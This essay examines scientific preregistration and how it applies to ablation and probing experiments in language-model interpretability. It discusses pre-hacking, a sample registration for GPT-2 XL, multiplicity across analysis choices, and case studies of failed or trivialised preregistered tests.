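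Studies in medicine and economics offer some support for preregistration. Kaplan and Irvin looked at large heart, lung and blood trials funded by the US government. They found that 17 of 30 trials showed a benefit before registration became compulsory in 2000, and 2 of 25 did afterwards. The change is large, but the sample is only 55 trials, and other things about medical research changed over the same years. In economics, Brodeur and colleagues examined 15,992 test statistics and concluded that preregistration with a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result becomes significant.

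Registered Reports also seem to be good in other respects. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a comparison in which 353 researchers rated 29 Registered Reports and 57 standard papers on similar topics. The Registered Reports scored much higher on rigour and overall quality, and the standard papers did not score higher on any of the 19 criteria.

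Protzko and colleagues reported in 2023 that studies using preregistration and other safeguards had replicated very well, and they credited the safeguards. Critics pointed out that the project had no control condition and that the team had not preregistered its main causal claim. The journal later retracted the paper.

Nobody has randomly assigned researchers to preregister or not and then tracked how well their findings held up. The existing evidence suggests that Registered Reports probably help and that ordinary preregistration may plausibly help, but it can't justify any particular reduction in the false-positive rate. The fall from 20% to 5% in the reworked example illustrates what preregistration could do if it worked well.

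### Weak theories, clever plans and hindsight

Szollosi and colleagues object that preregistration addresses the wrong problem. As Maziarz summarises their view, a result's credibility depends on how well a theory explains the phenomenon, and a good theory would leave researchers little freedom in how to test it. They are right that preregistering a poor hypothesis doesn't improve it. But theories of language models are far too imprecise to dictate which prompts to use or whether to use zero or mean ablation. Until that changes, researchers have to make those choices on other grounds, and it helps to know whether they made them before seeing the results.

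Maziarz worries that researchers will learn to game preregistration. Journals reward novelty, and results often depend on small decisions, so someone who knows a field well can guess which design will give the desired answer and register that one. Maziarz calls this "pre-hacking". The researcher follows the plan exactly, and the reported error rate is correct for that design, but the conclusion may still fail under another equally reasonable design.

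Preregistration still lets a researcher choose a method that favors the result they want, which is a particular problem for ablation. Li and Janson found that zero ablation typically harms performance much more than mean ablation on the Mary-and-John task, so a researcher can register whichever method is likely to give the drop they want. Registering both and requiring the claim to hold under each would prevent this, though it would reduce statistical power somewhat.

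Pre-hacking can also happen unintentionally across a whole field. If 20 teams each register an honest test of an effect that doesn't exist, we should expect about one false positive. Maziarz adds that teams have an incentive to make their designs differ, which leads to careful studies that contradict each other. Readers can use a registry to find the other 19 tests, although it doesn't prevent these problems.

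Protection from hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that a result was predictable once you know it, is not a proven benefit of preregistration, although advocates often claim it. In the first direct test, Blank and colleagues (2026) asked 351 people presenting posters at conferences how expected their findings seemed in retrospect. According to Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, the answers were unrelated to whether the presenters had preregistered (r = −0.01). The study relied on self-reports, and presenters who preregister may differ from those who don't. It also didn't examine whether preregistration limits hidden tries, so it doesn't affect the argument from severe testing.

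Preregistration also suits some kinds of work poorly. The Psychonomic Society's *Prediction, pre-specification and transparency*, written by a researcher who builds computer models of human reasoning, explains that someone inventing a new model has no analysis plan to register and can make only vague predictions. An open notebook, which records each decision as it happens, suits that stage better. Searching for an unknown circuit is similar. Researchers can explore in GPT-2 Small, keep a public log of what failed, and register a plan once they have a definite claim to test on new prompts or in a larger model.

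### A record of failed transfers

Registering one small-model experiment doesn't change P(L|S), but a large collection of registered tests could help researchers estimate it. Choi makes a related point about Maher's argument, which is that readers can't estimate a method's reliability, the share of its hypotheses that turn out to be true, if they see only the successes.

Suppose researchers take 20 well-confirmed findings from small models and test each in a larger one, and 8 of them transfer. If journals publish all 8 successes but only 2 of the 12 failures, the transfer rate in the literature will be 80% when the true rate is 40%. A registry that listed all 20 tests beforehand would show that 10 results were missing.

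Ensinck and Lakens estimated that close to half of the studies preregistered on the Open Science Framework, a popular public registry, remain unpublished. A common reason was a lack of clear positive findings. Somebody would still have to track down the missing results, but the registrations give them titles, dates and the names of people to ask.

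## How is an ablation experiment preregistered, and what can still go wrong?

Suppose a researcher registers only the prediction that induction heads will also matter for copying in a larger model. The researcher could then report a success or a failure by choosing which heads to ablate. In GPT-2 Medium, ablating the five strongest induction heads barely affects copying, while ablating the whole group around them nearly eliminates it.

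### What the plan should settle

The plan for an ablation study should specify the model and checkpoint, the rule for choosing components, the kind of ablation, the prompts, the score, the controls, the threshold for success, and a result that would count against the claim. It should also include settings that look like technical details, because they can change the result. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), researchers changed both the patching method and the way an automated circuit search in a Llama model combined scores across examples. The new circuit had less than 9% overlap with their reference circuit.

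The following registration is invented. It predicts a result in GPT-2 XL from Huang's result in GPT-2 Small.

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | In GPT-2 XL, as in GPT-2 Small, the heads that matter most for copying are mostly in the earliest layers. |
| Work already done | In GPT-2 Small, four of the five heads with the largest effects were in the first two layers (Huang). No ablations yet in GPT-2 XL. |
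| Model | The public GPT-2 XL checkpoint, identified by its file hash (48 layers, 1,200 heads) |
| Prompts | 400 new copying prompts from a stated word list and random seed: 200 for choosing heads, 200 for testing them |
| Score | Log-probability of the right word |
| Choosing heads | Ablate each head alone and take the 42 with the largest average effect (3.5% of all heads, the same share as five in GPT-2 Small). |
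| Kind of ablation | Mean ablation, then the whole procedure again with zero ablation |
| Controls | Ablate the 42 heads together and compare the damage with that from 999 random sets, matched layer by layer. If a layer has too few other heads, take the rest from the nearest layer that has some. |
| Supports the claim | At least 21 of the 42 heads are in the first eight layers, and at most 9 of the 999 sets do as much damage, under both kinds of ablation. |
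| Counts against it | Under either kind of ablation, 14 or fewer of the heads are in the first eight layers, or 10 or more sets do as much damage. |
| Inconclusive | Any other result, or any result at all if the intact model gets fewer than 80% of the prompts right |
| Wording | If the loss on a stated sample of ordinary text rises as much as the loss on copying, call these "generally important heads", not "copying heads". |

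The first two layers of GPT-2 Small and the first eight of GPT-2 XL each make up a sixth of their model. If the 42 heads were spread at random across GPT-2 XL, about seven would be in those eight layers. The prediction could easily fail, for example if GPT-2 XL relies mostly on induction heads in its middle layers.

Predicting only that ablating the chosen heads does more damage than ablating random ones would be much less useful. The researcher picks these heads because ablating them does a lot of damage, so the prediction should hold in almost any model.

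### Earlier proposals in machine learning

The sample preregistration gives a rule for choosing heads because the researcher doesn't yet know which heads the rule will pick. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) similarly suggested preregistering the method that researchers use to tune settings during training.

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) provides questions for preregistering several kinds of language-processing study and argues for Registered Reports. Workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tried that format in 2020 and 2021. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) notes that discussions of preregistration often leave unclear whether anyone reviews the plan.

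*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a lighter form of preregistration that needs no reviewers. Researchers complete the first part before training, to fix the question, the data and the measure of success. They complete the second after choosing a model but before opening the test data. In an ablation study, researchers could complete the first part before searching for attention heads and use the second to name the heads they found.

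Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use the form to predict depression from a survey of teenagers. Several needed reminders to commit to a definite choice. Three said, when asked, that they would go back to the test data if the test result was disappointing, which would have made their final scores unreliable unless they reported it. Six students are too few for a general conclusion, but filling in the form evidently didn't make its purpose clear to all of them.

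### When the answer takes three minutes

Huang's experiment on GPT-2 Small takes about three minutes and gives the same results every time. A researcher could therefore run it, register the results as a prediction, and run it again to confirm the prediction exactly. A psychologist who tried this would need new participants, who might behave differently from the first ones.

Horton and colleagues concluded that preregistration has little to offer for AI experiments when a run takes 30 seconds and costs a dollar. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion, because the low cost also makes it easier for researchers to make attempts they don't report.

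Vaccaro's subject is behavioural experiments, in which language models answer questions or negotiate as people might. Her taxonomy lists 31 choices that researchers can adjust after seeing results, from the version of the model to the rule for excluding outliers. To show how much such choices matter, she tested models for anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just seen. She combined nine models from three families with three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a reasonable answer, three ways of presenting it, five questions and two rules for outliers:

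9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

An anchoring index of 0 means the anchor had no effect, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from strongly negative, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Someone could pick three models from different families, choose settings that produce human-like scores, and report that human-like anchoring is consistent across models.

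Some of this variation may reflect real differences in how anchors affect different models and questions, rather than arbitrary choices. Each specification also uses only one question. Most studies would average over several, which would probably narrow the range. Vaccaro presents the simulation as an illustration and draws no conclusion about whether language models anchor.

Her point about agreement between models also applies to transfer. Suppose an ablation effect is absent from nine larger models, but each independently has a 20% chance of appearing to show it. At least three of the nine will appear to show it 26% of the time, while three models named in advance would all do so only 0.8% of the time. Finding the effect in three larger models is therefore much weaker evidence if the researcher tried nine than if the researcher named those three in advance.

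Most of Vaccaro's list applies, with small changes, to ablations. Researchers can still choose the model, prompts, score and exclusions after seeing results. Rules for refusals and repeated attempts usually don't matter, because an ablation study normally reads the model's scores for the next token directly. Ablation studies also involve choices that behavioural experiments don't, such as which components to remove and what replacement value to use.

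Vaccaro also answers the objection that anyone can check a computational result if the code is public. Public code lets other people repeat the reported analysis, but it doesn't show which others the researcher tried and dropped. Reviewers with deadlines seldom try the alternatives themselves, so it makes sense to ask the researcher, who already knows what happened.

### Registering every reasonable setting

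When runs take little compute, researchers can also improve the plan by registering many reasonable combinations of settings and reporting the results of all of them. Mahale (2026) did this for IOI in GPT-2 Small in *Explanation Multiplicity*. The plan crossed seven choices, including the search method, the type of ablation and the score, with every option taken from published software.

Mahale classified each circuit by size and by whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers. Of the 7,561 combinations that produced a circuit, 3,620 gave one mainly in early layers and 3,299 gave one mainly in late layers. Two combinations picked at random gave different classifications 73% of the time. When both had to use the same score, this fell only to 59%. Even among pairs of circuits of the same size, 27% differed in layer position.

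Registering one of these combinations would have stopped a researcher from trying the others and picking a preferred result, but the answer would still have depended on an arbitrary choice. These results don't mean that circuits are meaningless. Mahale's descriptions are also crude, and two circuits in different layers could be parts of the same mechanism, although other measurements in the study suggest that the circuits were not interchangeable.

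Mahale registered the study with unusual care, fixing the thresholds before the main run, drafting one abstract for each possible outcome, and keeping a dated log of every departure from the plan, with a note of whether the decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Even so, one of the seven search methods crashed every time. More than half of the remaining combinations produced no circuit, and these losses were so uneven that one of the four scores accounted for 52% of the results instead of a quarter. Mahale had seen signs of this in a small trial and disclosed them before registering.

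A planned comparison also turned out to be misleading, and an unplanned analysis was needed to correct it. Mahale had registered a test of whether real circuits and random ones of the same sizes differed in how often their descriptions changed. The random circuits' descriptions changed less often, at 68% against 73% for the real ones. But very large random circuits touch every head and MLP layer in the model, so they always get the same description. When the unplanned analysis compared circuits of equal size, the real circuits' descriptions changed less often, at 27% against 42% for the random ones.

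### Keeping the answer out of reach

No precaution fully solves the problem of peeking, but some make it harder to do or easier to detect.

**Disclosing pilot runs.** In Vaccaro's template, researchers report how many versions of the prompt they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. They also confirm that data collection hasn't begun. For an ablation, a useful disclosure might read "We ablated every head in GPT-2 Medium on 50 prompts and changed the score once." Researchers have to be honest for this to work, but a false statement is riskier than silence because a colleague may contradict it or someone may disprove it with a log file.

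Researchers can also preregister what they will do if certain problems arise in a pilot. In one of Vaccaro's examples, they use a longer prompt if accuracy is below 20% and harder questions if it is above 90%. An ablation plan could use a similar rule to avoid the floor and ceiling effects that Huang found.

**Dated commits.** Hofman and colleagues suggest saving the plan in the code repository, where version-control software such as Git records every change. But the date on a Git commit comes from the researcher's own computer and is easy to alter, so it's better to send a copy to a registry as well. Even a reliable date proves only that the plan existed by then, not that the experiment hadn't already been run.

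If developers register a forecast before training the model it concerns, they can't adjust the forecast to fit a known result. marin-community's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the documentation for one of a family of open models, describes a forecast of this kind. The developers used small training runs to predict the final loss of a model with 25 billion parameters, and the forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss. That percentage is less impressive than it sounds, because loss changes slowly with scale.

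That forecast was about performance, not the model's components. A researcher could register a prediction for a component ablation on the next release in an open model family before its weights are public. The new release may have a different design, which would make a failed prediction harder to interpret. Retraining a small model from a new random seed is quicker and avoids that problem, but it only tests whether the finding holds in other small models.

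The heads ranked almost the same on both halves of Huang's copying prompts (a rank correlation of 0.974), so anyone who had seen the results for one half could roughly predict the results for the other. A registered test on repeated passages from real documents would be a better safeguard.

A researcher can write the plan and have a team that hasn't seen the pilot results run the experiment. The plan then has to be clear enough for strangers to follow, which tends to expose unstated choices. Researchers currently get little reward for this work. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared platform where people could post replications, critiques and negative results that don't fit into papers, and revise them at any time.

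### Two failed predictions

In a 2026 project, a researcher trained transformers with 0.27 million to 13 million parameters on seven kinds of data, including board-game moves and Bach's music. For mazes and web-server logs, the researcher preregistered predictions by putting them in a public repository before training the models.

The hypothesis was that a model's residual stream holds information if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. To test this, the researcher used a probe, a small network trained to read the information from the stream. The measure was the probe's score on the trained transformer minus its score on an untrained one. The predictions were therefore about what a model contains, not the effect of ablating part of it.

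To continue a path through a maze, a model needs its current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell. The researcher therefore predicted that the gap for the starting cell would be at most 0.10, but it was 0.15.

The researcher then narrowed the hypothesis. Attention might carry information forward from particular places in the input whether or not the model needs it, while information that the model has to work out for itself would still be absent if it was useless. Four days after registering the maze prediction, the researcher registered two more for the server logs:

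| Information | Prediction | Gap found | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the first request | Present (at least 0.10) | 0.17 | Correct |
| Running count of large responses | Absent (at most 0.10) | 0.29, or 0.22 after a correction | Wrong |

The researcher corrected for position in the session because the count tends to rise as a session goes on, so a probe might only be detecting how far along the session is. The researcher thought of this correction only after seeing the result. That would be a concern if the correction had made the prediction succeed, but the prediction failed with and without it, and both figures are in the write-up.

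After this second failure, the researcher kept only the claim about information carried forward, gave it about a 40% chance of surviving the next serious test, and did not claim that it applies to large language models. Without the dated record, the researcher could easily have presented the final version as the original idea, supported by the mazes and the logs. The record shows that the maze result inspired this version, so that result can't also count as a successful prediction. The researcher's tally of two successes out of two seems to overlook this, since only the result for the first request was a real prediction.

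The plan left several choices open. The limit of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary, and the maze prediction would have succeeded with a limit of 0.20. The write-up reports the maze gap at layer 5 and the first-request gap at layer 3. Letting researchers pick the layer with the largest gap makes it easier to confirm a prediction that something is present and harder to confirm a prediction that it is absent. The plan should therefore name the layer or a rule for choosing it.

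The reporting was also incomplete. The table of results omits another failed prediction, that the models would hold information about distance in the maze, which appears only in the closing tally.

### Tests that cannot fail

Setting a threshold in advance doesn't help if the result is bound to meet it. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) set four numerical tests for an explanation of a two-layer, 104,000-parameter transformer that had learned to track nested brackets. The explanation had to match the model's behaviour and weights, and predict the effects of patching and ablating its parts.

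The original plan was to write the explanation as a separate program. McCann instead used the trained model itself, tidied up and labelled. The weights then matched perfectly, because McCann was comparing the model with itself.

McCann also replaced the planned method for predicting the effects of interventions. The original method estimated each effect from the model's gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. In five trained models, the correlation between predicted and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, below the required 0.99. The new method adds up gradients along the whole path from the ablated state to the normal one. The result is mathematically equal to the effect of mean ablation, apart from a small approximation error, so the correlation rose above 0.999.

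McCann acknowledges that three of the four tests had become trivial. The remaining test, on behaviour, failed with a score of 0.000174 against a limit of 0.0001, and McCann reported the failure without moving the limit. The paper calls a change in the training method the project's only departure from the original plan, but it also reports replacing the explanation and the prediction method.

A more informative test used the first model to predict the effects of ablations in four others, trained from different random seeds. The first model predicted the others to some extent, but the correlations, between 0.52 and 0.69, were well below the registered standard even though all five models had the same size and design.

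Before registering a test, researchers can check that it isn't trivial by trying it on an explanation they know to be wrong. McCann made a wrong explanation by blurring the part of the model that represents how deeply the brackets are nested. The blurred version's score on the behaviour test was 977 times as bad as the real model's, so that test could detect a bad explanation. For the GPT-2 XL registration, the equivalent would be running the analysis on 42 random heads. If those heads also passed, the researcher would need a different test.
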